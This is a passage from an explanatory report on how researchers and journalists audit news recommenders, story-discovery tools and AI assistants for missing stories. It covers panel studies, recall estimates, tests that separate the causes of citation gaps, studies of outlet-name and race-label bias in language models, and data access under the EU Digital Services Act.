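People notice an absence most easily when they already know what should be there. From about 2011, small business owners complained that the review site Yelp was hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They noticed the missing reviews because they followed their own pages closely. They compared notes on Yelp's forums, and customers posted new reviews to see whether they would appear.

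Some users thought Yelp's filter instead hid reviews by people who had no profile picture, few friends or few other reviews. The owners could see that reviews had disappeared, but their evidence couldn't show why, because an owner who refused to advertise and lost no reviews had little reason to post about it. Shen and colleagues report that the resulting lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence.

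In news, the people with this kind of knowledge include local residents, specialists, and journalists who know what they have published. The journalist who tested ChatGPT's search for Poynter had to know which newspapers were Florida's largest to notice that they were missing. An auditor looking for missing local stories should therefore recruit people from the places concerned, because a random sample of the app's users would include very few of them.

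### Putting feeds side by side

Readers without such knowledge can compare what they see with what others see. In the Danish workshops, participants compared their recommendations and discussed the differences. Deng and colleagues mention Search Atlas, a research tool that shows the Google results a person might get in different countries side by side.

The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, made such comparisons on a much larger scale with its Citizen Browser project. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains that paid panelists installed a desktop program that opened their Facebook accounts one to three times a day and saved what it found. A public tool, Split Screen, then compared the news shown to different groups, such as Trump and Biden voters.

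The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) gives the example of a Daily Wire story that was recorded in the feeds of 2.9 percent of Trump voters and no Biden voters. But the program saved only the top seven posts each time it captured a feed, and at most 21 a day. Biden voters could have seen the story further down their feeds, or at another hour, without the program recording it.

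In January 2021 The Markup reported that very few stories about the Capitol riot had reached both Trump and Biden voters in its panel. Some of that separation probably came from the sampling, because with only a few posts from each visit, even two Biden voters would often have had different stories. An auditor could measure this by splitting the Biden voters at random into two groups and counting the stories that reached both. If that overlap was much larger than the one between Biden and Trump voters, politics would be a better explanation than chance.

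Even then, the cause might be the panelists' own choice of friends and groups rather than Facebook's ranking, since those choices determined much of what Facebook could show them. The Markup did not claim that Facebook had targeted stories at either group of panelists.

Comparing feeds also can't reveal a story that nobody got. Split Screen ignored anything that reached fewer than seven panelists, so it would never have shown a story that Facebook had buried for everyone. To find such stories, an auditor could list everything published by the outlets a panelist follows and check which posts never reached that person's feed. The program would then have to save the whole feed, not only the top.

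In September 2021, Facebook began changing its website code in a way that interfered with automated data collection, according to The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021). The change also affected accessibility features for visually impaired users. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* describes the disruption to Citizen Browser as temporary.

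A newer panel, the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, records what people do online and what platforms show them. It collects data through Android and iOS apps as well as a browser extension, which matters because browser records miss most of what people see in smartphone apps. Researchers and journalists elsewhere can apply to use the data. The observatory's *Approved Projects* include one on how people use generative AI to find news. Such a panel could show which outlets assistants cite to real users, whereas most audits of assistants so far have used questions written by researchers.

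### Comparing a personal page with everything published

Omissions are easiest to see when you have a list of everything that was available. Researchers used such a list to audit MyNews, a personalised page that a leading news website in Cyprus launched in January 2020. For ten days that spring, 18 registered users read the site in a special browser. A plug-in recorded their clicks, their MyNews pages, the site's front page and every story the site published, about 207 a day.

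The researchers asked six of the users to click only on one kind of news each, such as politics or sport, and let the other 12 read whatever they liked. The six were in effect human sock puppets, but imperfect ones, since about 14 percent of their clicks were on other subjects. Stories on a user's assigned subject typically made up about twice as large a share of that user's page as of the site's total output. Even so, only about a fifth of the recommendations matched the assigned subject, and that share didn't rise over the ten days.

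The full list of stories helps explain why. MyNews had to show about 30 stories, all less than a day old, but the site published only about 11 political stories a day. Even if the algorithm had picked all of them, they would have filled only about two fifths of the page. Without the list, an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm was suppressing politics.

The list also showed which topics were underrepresented on each page. Lifestyle and gossip made up 6.6 percent of the site's output but 19.4 percent of the editors' front page, while economic and international news got less than their share. MyNews gave the economy and public health less than their share during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, whereas the editors gave public health more than its share.

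That contrast is worrying, but the audit's design may partly explain it. None of the six users had public health as an assigned subject, so their clicks may have trained the algorithm not to show it to them. The figures for the other 12 users alone would be a fairer test, though 12 people are too few to represent the site's 1.5 million monthly users.

The participants did not have to notice anything themselves. They supplied the clicks and the pages, and the researchers found the gaps by comparing those pages with the site's output. In the Twitter case, by contrast, users suspected a problem and designed the tests. A news organisation could combine the two approaches by giving readers the full list of the day's stories and asking which ones they wish they had seen.

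### Volunteers, privacy and pay

People who let an auditor watch their screens differ from the general population. About 95 percent of those invited to join Citizen Browser never completed registration. In December 2020, 28 percent of its panel had voted for Trump, compared with 47 percent of voters nationally, and 6 percent were Hispanic, compared with 16 percent of the population. The program did not run on phones, which excluded people who get online only by phone.

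The Markup published the panel's makeup beside the national figures so readers could judge the gaps. The shortage of Trump voters matters less for Split Screen than it seems, because the tool compares percentages within each group. A bigger problem is that Trump voters who agree to install such a program may have different feeds from those who refuse, and weighting by age or vote can't fully correct for that.

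Donated feeds also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Citizen Browser's software automatically removed names, comments and photos before anyone at The Markup could see the data, and deleted the raw files after a month. An outside security firm checked the system. Such protection removes details that could help an auditor explain a feed, such as which friend shared a story.

Users who audit systems on social media usually do this work unpaid. All 12 practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues paid their users, but several didn't know how to set pay for an open-ended search for faults. Paying per fault would reward people for reporting trivial ones, and people paid by the hour would earn the same even if they found nothing.

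People affected by a harm are often the best placed to recognise it, so taking part in an audit can expose them to more of it. Deng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to rely less on the most vulnerable groups, but warn that automated substitutes could cause new harms.

They also suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish it if the company doesn't fix it by a deadline. This would give companies some protection from sudden bad publicity and give users some leverage. Twitter had already tried a related idea in 2021, a "bias bounty" that invited people to find harmful biases in its cropping algorithm. To report a missing news story, a user would also have to save the app's list and show that the story was available at the time. Otherwise, the company could reply that it had nothing to fix.

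## How do journalists informally audit the tools that pick stories for them?

Journalists can check a news discovery tool by looking through the low-ranked items they would normally skip. *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* (Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos, 2023) describes science journalists who did this to find out what they would miss by relying on such a tool. It calls these checks "ad-hoc audits" and likens them to user-engaged auditing.

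### A tool for finding science stories

Eleven science journalists, some freelance and some on staff, tried out a prototype during interviews of about an hour each. The prototype held about 18,500 computer science papers from 2022, all posted on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review. Such papers usually come without a press release, so journalists get little help finding the interesting ones.

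The prototype gave each paper a newsworthiness score from 0 to 100. To build the score, the researchers had crowdworkers rate abstracts for topicality, controversy, and the size and direction of the work's likely impact, then trained a model to predict the combined rating from the text. A second score measured how closely a paper resembled a chosen outlet's past stories. The language model GPT-3 also suggested story angles. Journalists could filter papers by date or newsworthiness and rank them by either score.

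Before the interviews, the researchers compared the ranking with the judgement of two people who had worked as science reporters. These experts considered eight of the top ten papers newsworthy, and ten of the top 15. Both figures measure precision, the share of selected papers that are newsworthy. Measuring omissions requires recall, the share of all newsworthy papers that the tool selected, which Nishal and colleagues don't report. But their figures imply that two of the five papers ranked 11th to 15th were newsworthy, so a journalist who stopped at ten would have missed them.

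The journalists mostly explored the top of the list, and several set a minimum score. But a data and technology reporter at a general news outlet checked the bottom to see what would be "lost in that low newsworthiness" and found highly technical machine learning papers. This made the reporter more confident in the top-ranked papers and in the ranking as a whole, which the reporter called "probably a good filter for my life".

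### Was the trust earned?

The dull papers at the bottom were weak evidence that the ranking was good. Even a mediocre score can usually separate an obvious story from an obscure technical paper. Mistakes are more likely in the middle of the list, where the differences are smaller.

The reporter may also have overlooked the same kinds of stories as the tool. The researchers computed a measure of jargon as one of the features for the newsworthiness score. If jargon lowers a paper's score, a journalist who finds jargon dull will agree with the low score, even when the paper contains a good story. Another participant saw no story in one paper's title, then read a suggested angle and realised the paper was about racial differences in Covid-19 projections.

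Nishal and colleagues did not test whether these checks catch real bias. They could have secretly lowered the score of every paper on one subject and counted how many journalists noticed. Few might have, since participants in the Glasgow search-engine workshops overlooked a planted result until the facilitators prompted them. The science journalists may also have explored more than they would on a deadline, because a researcher was asking them about the scores.

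One participant said the tool needed little trust because a journalist would vet every lead anyway, and that two stories a year would justify checking it weekly. But journalists can't vet leads the tool never shows them. A tool could produce two good stories a year for years while missing most of the stories on its subject.

### Five checks and their limits

Algorithm Tips, the tool for finding leads about government algorithms, allowed some checks that the science prototype did not. *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee, 2021) describes how eight journalists used it for eight weeks. Software collected and ranked the documents. Each week, a journalism student reviewed some of them and wrote a title and summary for those that became leads.

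**Sorting in reverse** shows journalists the leads with the lowest scores. A good story among them is strong evidence of a fault, and several on the same subject suggest that the tool undervalues that subject. This check is especially useful for the science prototype's outlet score, which is higher for leads that resemble past stories. Leads on a subject that an outlet has always neglected will rank low, and a reporter who trusts the score will continue to neglect that subject.

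**Lowering the threshold** brings in leads just below the cut-off, where good ones are likely to be more common than at the bottom. Two of the science journalists looked for papers with middling scores, hoping to find stories that competitors had missed. If a reporter keeps finding good leads with each step down, the cut-off is too high. But a reporter would probably stop long before reaching a good paper that the tool had scored at 5 out of 100.

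**Filtering by topic or date** can reveal good leads that never reach the top of the full list. The science prototype had no topic filter or search box, and almost all the journalists asked for one or the other. It did have a date filter, which they used differently. One reporter for a general outlet considered a paper too old to be news after a few days, while a freelancer was willing to go back two years. Comparing the results for the two periods would show what the shorter one leaves out.

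Filtered results can mislead, though. Algorithm Tips lets users filter by level of government, but the student reviewed the 25 top-ranked federal documents each week and only the top five local ones. Someone who didn't know this might find few local leads and conclude that cities rarely use algorithms.

**Looking up a known story** is the only one of these checks that can expose a gap in what the tool collected. If the story is there with a low score, the ranking is at fault. If it isn't there, the tool may never have collected it, or the search may have failed. Algorithm Tips searches only a lead's title, summary, topic, and the people and organisations it names. The student wrote titles and summaries without acronyms, so a search for a system's official acronym might miss a lead that is there. A journalist should try several descriptions before deciding that a story is missing. This check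 also tends to make the tool look more complete than it is, because a journalist usually knows about a story only after somebody else has found it.

**Comparing the score with one's own judgement** works best for experienced reporters. Three of the science journalists, each with more than ten years' experience, paid little attention to the newsworthiness score at first. The comparison can help correct either the journalist's judgement or the score. An Algorithm Tips user described passing over a lead, then wanting to look again after seeing that crowdworkers had rated it highly. To find the tool's omissions, journalists have to look for strong leads with low scores.

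Journalists who check a tool by comparing its scores with their own judgement will miss any story that both undervalue. The check may also become less useful over time. Two newer science journalists wanted to use the scores to learn what editors would buy, and if their judgement grew closer to the tool's, they would notice fewer disagreements.

Newsrooms can also count what they publish. For *Computational News Discovery*, Diakopoulos (2020) interviewed 18 people who built or used tools for finding stories. Some fact-checkers worried that software for spotting checkable claims was biased, so they tracked their coverage to keep a balance between political sides. This would show whether they had checked one side more than the other, but not which claims the software had missed.

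### Documents that never reach the list

Algorithm Tips searches Google each week for 67 terms, such as "algorithm" and "risk assessment", and collects up to 100 results for each. It searches only government sites ending in ".gov", and leaves out the National Institutes of Health because its research papers had swamped the early results. The tool would miss a city's scoring system if the city used a ".org" address, called the system something else, or never described it online, and sorting the results would not reveal the omission. One of the eight journalists asked which websites and search terms the tool used and how they might affect the choice of stories.

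Many documents that the software did collect never reached the journalists either. The student had time to review 40 documents a week, about 5 percent of the total, which implies that the software collected about 800. In the sample used to train the ranking model, 42 percent of documents were relevant. At that rate, a week's collection would contain about 340 relevant documents, and even if all 40 that the student reviewed were relevant, the journalists would have seen only about 12 percent of them. The share of relevant documents in a week's collection may have been lower than in the sample, because the weekly searches discarded anything found before.

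Diakopoulos and colleagues did not intend the tool to be complete. They assumed that journalists would be satisfied with some good leads, and a user of another tool similarly described it to Diakopoulos as a quick screen. An incomplete tool is reasonable for finding stories, but if a search turns up no leads about a police department's algorithms, a reporter can't conclude that the department has none.

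Newer tools extend the search to public meetings. An editor at MPR News in Minnesota was using one called LocalLens when its report on a school district meeting mentioned the cost of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. No reporter had attended the meeting. According to Current's *Building audience trust*, a journalist then searched more LocalLens reports and found a similar case in a district across the state. Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that similarly picked up references to unusual spending in a finance board discussion that had seemed routine. Hearst newspapers have a tool called Assembly for the same purpose, according to INMA's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*.

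These successes show that the tools find stories reporters would have missed, but not how many stories the tools miss. A newsroom could estimate that number by having a reporter watch a few randomly chosen meetings in full, list every possible story, and check which ones the tool had reported. The test would not cover meetings without a recording or transcript.

### Estimating how many leads were missed

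A random sample from below the cut-off can provide an estimate of how many good leads a tool ranked too low. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 leads, and a journalist reads the top 50 and finds 30 newsworthy. The journalist then picks 60 of the other 950 at random and finds three newsworthy ones, or 5 percent. If the same share holds for all 950:

missed leads = 950 × 3/60 = 47.5, or about 48

recall = 30 / (30 + 47.5) = 39%

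The tool seems to have ranked more good leads below the top 50 than within it. A journalist who read only the top 50 would probably still be pleased, since 60 percent of those leads were good.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only three leads. The table shows the 95 percent confidence interval.

| | Newsworthy share below the cut-off | Leads missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1% | 10 | 75% |
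| Best estimate | 5% | 48 | 39% |
| High end | 14% | 132 | 19% |

The tool may therefore have found anywhere from a fifth to three quarters of the good leads. If the journalist had sampled 300 leads and found 15 good ones, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 30 to 50 percent. Few reporters have time to read 300 extra leads, but they could check ten a week and reach the sample of 60 in six weeks. The journalist could combine the weekly results as long as nobody changed the tool in the meantime.

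Suppose the journalist checks only the 20 lowest-ranked leads and finds no good ones. The journalist still knows almost nothing about the other 930 leads below the cut-off, and all 48 good leads the tool missed could lie between ranks 51 and 400. The 3/n rule for zero counts doesn't help, because it assumes a random sample. The test is also easy to pass, since even a tool that ranked all 1,000 leads at random would have about a one in five chance of putting no good ones in the bottom 20.

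A random sample of 20 would be fairer but too small, since more than a third of such samples would contain none of the 48 missed leads. Because a low score could make a good lead look dull, the journalist should also judge the sampled leads without seeing their scores, ideally after mixing them with some from the top of the list.

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, ran a small test of this kind. Their tool used Google Alerts to find articles about AI in journalism. A language model then picked out ways newsrooms were using AI and rated each from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness. In one week, the tool produced 274 possible leads from 89 articles. One of the researchers, a reporter on that beat, rated a random sample of 20 leads.

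When the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as high, the model's precision and recall were both 50 percent, so it gave a rating below 4 to half the leads that the reporter rated highly. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 20 leads. Precision and recall of 50 percent mean that hits, misses and false alarms were equally common, so there were at most six of each, and the reporter rated at most 12 leads highly. Even with 12, the true recall could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent.

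When the model rated a lead lower than the reporter did, it seemed to undervalue practical impact compared with technical innovation. A reporter who knows this can search the low-rated leads for practical stories instead of reading them all.

Another reporter might have found different omissions, because any estimate of missed leads depends on who decides what counts as a good lead. In an earlier test, three of the researchers rated 75 uses of AI from 20 articles, and their agreement ranged from barely better than chance to fair.

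The researchers also checked how many of those 75 known examples each model found in the articles. OpenAI's o3 missed three and GPT-4o missed 24. GPT-5, the newest of the five models tested, missed 15, so a newsroom shouldn't assume that a newer model will miss fewer. It should keep a list of known items and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

### Making tools easier to check

A journalist can sample rejected leads only if the tool keeps them and lets users see them. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, has software that ranks claims by how checkable they are, and users can scroll down to claims that aren't worth checking. The developers included these claims partly to collect feedback for training the software, but seeing them also lets fact-checkers look for mistakes. Algorithm Tips users, by contrast, couldn't see the documents that the student had rejected or never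 opened.

*Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* (Howe, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes AI4Reporters, a prototype for covering the California legislature. It produces a tip sheet for every discussion of a bill, whether or not anything unusual happened. Reporters can select tip sheets by subject, committee, lawmaker, keyword or place, so they can look up a quiet discussion as easily as a dramatic one.

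The prototype also explains why a discussion might be interesting. It looks for signs such as a close vote, a lawmaker who breaks with the party, an argument, or an unusually large number of witnesses. From these explanations, a reporter can infer what the prototype would overlook, such as an important bill that passes unanimously with little debate. Selections are harder to explain when a model has learned newsworthiness from examples. Diakopoulos points out that written rules make editorial decisions explicit, while a trained model learns them from the examples its developers chose.

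Visible scores help too, especially if the tool shows the parts of each score separately. Some of the science journalists wanted to know what went into the newsworthiness score and suggested showing a score for each news value. A reporter could then re-sort the papers by likely impact alone and see which ones had ranked low only because they weren't controversial. But scores can influence the journalist's judgement, so a tool should let users hide them during a check.

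Most explanations cover only the leads a tool recommends, but knowing why a lead ranked low is more useful for finding omissions. If the tool showed that a paper had lost points for jargon, for example, a journalist could look for other jargon-heavy papers with interesting results.

Journalists can use logs to check a tool after it has run. Each lead in Algorithm Tips showed the search term that found it, the date, and links to the original document and a saved copy. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) describes a document search tool that keeps a chain of citations, so a journalist can trace its findings back to their sources. But these records only cover what a tool found. To investigate an omission, a journalist also needs a list of what the tool collected and rejected, with the scores and the model version.

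A log of each step matters more when a tool does several jobs. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025) describes TeleFlash, a prototype that filters information, summarises it and writes reports. If a fact is missing from a report, only such a log would show which step left it out.

The same language model can return different leads from the same articles. The tool that Hagar, Silver and colleagues built cost about 15 cents a run, so a newsroom could run it twice on the same articles and compare the results. A single run could have missed any lead that appears in only one of the two. To find leads that both runs missed, the newsroom would still need a random sample or a list of known items.

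Personalisation would make most of these checks harder. Journalists who tried both prototypes asked for tools that learn their preferences, and one Algorithm Tips user wanted to stop seeing certain types of leads. A tool that learned from such requests would hide whatever the journalist had once found dull, including subjects that later became important. Nishal and colleagues suggest letting users sort by the personalised score, so they can still reach items with low scores.

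Even without personalisation, competitors' coverage may not reveal much about what a tool leaves out. One science journalist worried that 20 or 30 reporters on the same beat would all use the same tool and chase the same stories. They would also miss the same stories, so comparing their coverage would not show the omissions.

A tool could do some of the sampling itself. Besides the 35 top-ranked documents, the Algorithm Tips student reviewed five random ones each week, or 40 over the eight weeks. The share of those 40 that were relevant would give a rough estimate of how many relevant documents the ranking had missed. Other tools could mix a few random low-ranked leads into each day's list without labelling them, and count how often journalists pursue one.

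## How can an auditor tell what caused an omission?

Suppose an auditor never sees an AI assistant cite a particular newspaper. The newspaper may have a paywall or block the assistant's crawler, or the AI company may have no licence to use its articles. The assistant's search may rank the newspaper too low, the company may have a rule against it, or the assistant may have adapted to one user's history. The omission may also be due to chance, because the same question can bring up different sources each time. The auditor can tell these causes apart because each would produce a different test result.

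| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question many times, each time in a new session | The newspaper turns up in some answers |
| The user's history | Ask from the user's account and from a new account at the same time, repeatedly | The newspaper is missing only from the user's account |
| Low rank | Search for the exact headline of one of its articles, then for the subject | The article appears for the headline but not for the subject |
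| Paywall | Ask about facts found only in its free articles, then about facts found only in its paywalled ones | The assistant cites only the free articles |
| Blocked crawler | Compare citations before and after the newspaper lifts its block | Citations begin soon afterwards |
| No licence | Compare citations before and after a licensing deal that leaves crawler access unchanged | Citations rise after the deal |
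| A deliberate rule | Give the assistant the newspaper's articles, first under its own name and then under another outlet's | The assistant leaves them out only under the newspaper's own name |

Random variation is the easiest cause to test. An auditor needs about 30 answers without a citation to rule out a true citation rate of 10 percent, by the 3/n rule.

Comparing two accounts also requires repeated tests. If the newspaper appears in 3 of 20 answers from a new account and none of 20 from the user's account, the difference could easily be chance. If it appears in 6 of 20 and none of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time.

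Tests that compare two periods need a second newspaper as a control, because the assistant or the news may change in the meantime. Suppose a newspaper lifts its block and its share of answers rises from 1 to 9 percent. Over the same weeks, a similar newspaper that changed nothing rises from 10 to 13 percent. The auditor should subtract the control's rise from the newspaper's:

effect of lifting the block = (9 − 1) − (13 − 10) = 5 percentage points

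Causes are hard to separate without such a change. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, for example, Grok often cited the BBC and Claude never did. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) concludes that such differences almost certainly reflect both companies' compliance with the BBC's restrictions and the quality of their search.

That is plausible for Claude, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Flash cited the BBC in 6.9 percent of answers and Gemini 3 Pro in only 4.1 percent. Google presumably has the same access to the BBC for both, and with 2,100 answers from each model, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Something about the models or the way they search must also matter.

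A deliberate rule is the hardest cause to establish from outside. An assistant that drops articles only when they carry a certain newspaper's name may be following a company rule, or it may have acquired a bias against the newspaper from its training data. The assistant's own explanation is not reliable evidence of the cause. The auditor would need the company's instructions to the model, or internal documents about them.

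### Outlet names or article content?

An auditor usually can't see which articles a deployed assistant's search step found. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a fixed pool of articles and asking it to use them. They then know every article the model left out. Paywalls, crawler blocks and search rankings can't have caused those omissions, because the model had the text of every article.

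Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used such a pool to find out whether models respond to an outlet's name or to what it publishes. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning report on the same event. Five models answered a question about each event and cited the articles they used. The researchers ran every question with the articles in both orders, so that a habit of citing the first one would cancel out. They measured the tilt with a citation preference index:

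index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited the left-leaning articles more often, though the tilt was modest. GPT-4o's index was 9.15 percent, which means that about 55 percent of its citations were to left-leaning articles. For the other models, that share was between 52 and 55 percent.

The researchers then repeated the test without the outlets' names, and again with the names swapped, so that the left-leaning article seemed to come from the right-leaning outlet. Suppose the text of the articles adds an amount c to the index and the names add s. The three versions should then give:

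real names: c + s

no names: c

swapped names: c − s

The results closely fitted this pattern. Removing the names greatly reduced the tilt, and swapping them lowered the index by about the same amount again. The models still slightly preferred the left when they saw no names, so the text had some effect, but the names accounted for most of the tilt. The models could also identify an outlet's politics much better than an article's. GPT-4o classified 99.8 percent of articles correctly from the outlet's name alone but only 64 percent from the text, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

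The experiment shows that outlet names affected the models' choices, but not that politics was the reason. A model might cite an outlet because it associates the name with accurate reporting. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, ran a similar test with 12 models and 3,855 events, and asked explicitly about journalistic standards. Swapping the names again changed which articles the models chose, particularly for larger models. To separate politics from reputation, an auditor could swap names only between left- and right-leaning outlets with similar reliability ratings.

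Even the form of an outlet's name can affect a model's choice. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when Khan and colleagues gave its full name, but in only 53 percent when they used its X handle. An auditor should therefore label outlets exactly as the product does.

Telling the models to be unbiased made the tilt worse in nearly all cases in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues found that it did little. Specially designed prompts may work better. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, report that prompts found by a software search made models less sensitive to outlet names. Hiding the names also reduces the tilt, but it would remove a useful clue that a source is unreliable.

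Dai and colleagues also ran the pairs through six conventional search methods, and the index for each stayed within about 3 points of zero. This suggests that the tilt arises when a model writes the answer. But these methods mainly match articles to the words or meaning of a query, whereas Google's ranking also depends on how authoritative an outlet is. A commercial search engine could therefore add a tilt before the model receives the articles.

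### How much does the prompt matter?

Models now rank social media posts as well as news articles. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models saw only the text of each post, cut off at 200 characters, without author names or like counts. The six prompts ranged from a bare "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, engaging, informative or thought-provoking ones. The researchers ran each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt 100 times, producing 5,400 lists. The paper's figure of 540,000 corresponds to the total number of posts the models chose from, at 100 per list.

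On X, the researchers could estimate authors' politics from their profiles and sample posts. Left-leaning authors had written 17.9 percent of the posts in the pool but about 27 percent of those the models picked. The share from right-leaning authors fell from 43.4 to about 39 percent. Right-leaning authors still had the larger share of the lists, although Pagan and colleagues describe the result as inverting the political composition of the pool. The selection ratio describes it better: a post by a left-leaning author was about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as one by a right-leaning author.

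The size of this tilt depended heavily on the prompt. Left-leaning authors gained about 17 percentage points when the researchers asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate, but almost nothing when they asked for posts likely to be popular. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have reported a large political bias or almost none.

The bare prompt produced the second-strongest preference for polarising posts, behind only the prompt that asked for debate, so it was not a neutral baseline either. To learn how a product behaves, an auditor therefore has to use the product's own instructions, which companies often keep secret, or report results for a range of prompts.

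The models weren't shown who had written the posts, so the political tilt must have come from the text. The subject of the posts could explain it. The models favoured posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, so left-leaning authors would gain if they wrote more about the news. Pairing left- and right-leaning posts on the same subject would test this. Dai and colleagues used news articles paired in this way and found little tilt once the names were removed.

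*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision closer to the one a news discovery tool makes. The researchers told eight models to act as the assignment editor of a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. Each model got a list of 20 fictional missing-person cases and had to pick a few, such as two or five, for reporters to pursue. The researchers assigned race and gender at random, so the same disappearance could involve a Black man in one trial and a white woman in the next. Any consistent difference in how often the models picked each group must therefore have come from the race and gender labels, not the circumstances of the cases.

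American news organisations have historically given missing white women more attention than other missing people. Most of the models instead picked people described as Black more often than people described as white, and GPT-4o picked them about twice as often. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking picked the two groups almost equally often.

When the researchers replaced the labels with names that Americans associate with each group, the gap largely disappeared. It returned when they gave both the name and the label. An auditor who had used only names, as in the résumé tests of hiring, would have found little racial preference in most models.

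Random assignment shows that the labels changed the models' choices, but not why. Long and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias, or that the models treat race as a sign of vulnerability. An auditor could test the second idea by stating each missing person's income and living situation. If the models were using race as a substitute for those facts, the gap should shrink.

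The models also chose different kinds of cases for coverage. Missing children made up about 75 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's picks but only about 25 percent of o3-mini's. GPT-4o almost never picked anyone aged 65 or over. A newsroom that switched models could therefore start missing a different kind of story without changing its instructions.

Instructions made little difference while the researchers were developing this experiment. In a later poster with newer models, Long and colleagues randomly varied whether the instructions asked for equal treatment, social justice or journalistic principles. This time, the wording did affect the level of bias. The newer models may follow such instructions more closely, or the later instructions may have differed more from one another.

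### From the experiment to the app

Researchers usually run these experiments through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts directly to a model. The consumer app may add hidden instructions, the user's location, memories of earlier conversations and its own search. A ranking system on a social network also has data on likes, replies and users' habits, which Pagan and colleagues left out. These additions could strengthen or cancel a bias found through the API.

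The same model can produce different results when the form of the test changes. Khan and colleagues found that when they asked models directly which outlets they preferred, the rankings often differed from those implied by the models' choices between articles. They therefore recommend auditing models under conditions close to real use.

Recommenders pose a similar problem. According to AlgorithmWatch, most people use the mobile apps, which may recommend different things from the website. But a web browser is much easier to automate than a phone. Software such as Frida can help auditors automate apps, though this still takes more work.

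An auditor can check whether API results apply to an app by putting the same sample of questions to both on the same day. If an outlet's share of citations is similar in both, the auditor can run the rest of the test through the API, which is usually cheaper. If not, the API results apply only to the model.

Companies can also change a model without announcing it. If an auditor asks all the local news questions one week and all the national news questions the next, a change to the model between the two weeks would look like a difference between local and national news. Alternating the two kinds of question avoids this, because any change then affects both. The auditor can also repeat a small set of fixed questions every day. If the answers suddenly change, the product has probably changed.

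Repeating a question measures random variation in its answers, but not variation between questions. Dai and colleagues ran their whole set five times and calculated confidence intervals from the results. These intervals show how much the index might change in another run with the same articles, but not how much it might change with another year's news. An auditor with a limited budget will often learn more from new questions than from further repeats of the old ones.

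The auditor should save the account settings, the location and each outlet's crawler instructions for that day, along with the questions, answers, dates and model names. Without the crawler instructions, nobody can later tell whether an outlet was blocking the assistant.

### Legal access to data

A company's terms of service can stop an audit even where no law forbids it. In a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a US federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms for the research they planned would not be a crime under the country's main computer-crime law. The company can still close the auditor's accounts or sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for scraping posts from the platform. The campaign group had published counts of hateful posts there. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the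 group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit takes time and money that a small newsroom may not have.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some data. The act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks". Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

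Missing news can qualify as a systemic risk because the Digital Services Act explicitly mentions media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether the summaries in Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites.

The rules will soon cover ChatGPT too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot on the list. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, so researchers can't yet use them in December 2026. Peers (2026),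 in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October, mentions no later designations, so stand-alone chatbots such as Claude and Perplexity seem to remain outside these rules.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT can also answer from its training data alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may find it harder to get data on news that ChatGPT leaves out when it doesn't search.

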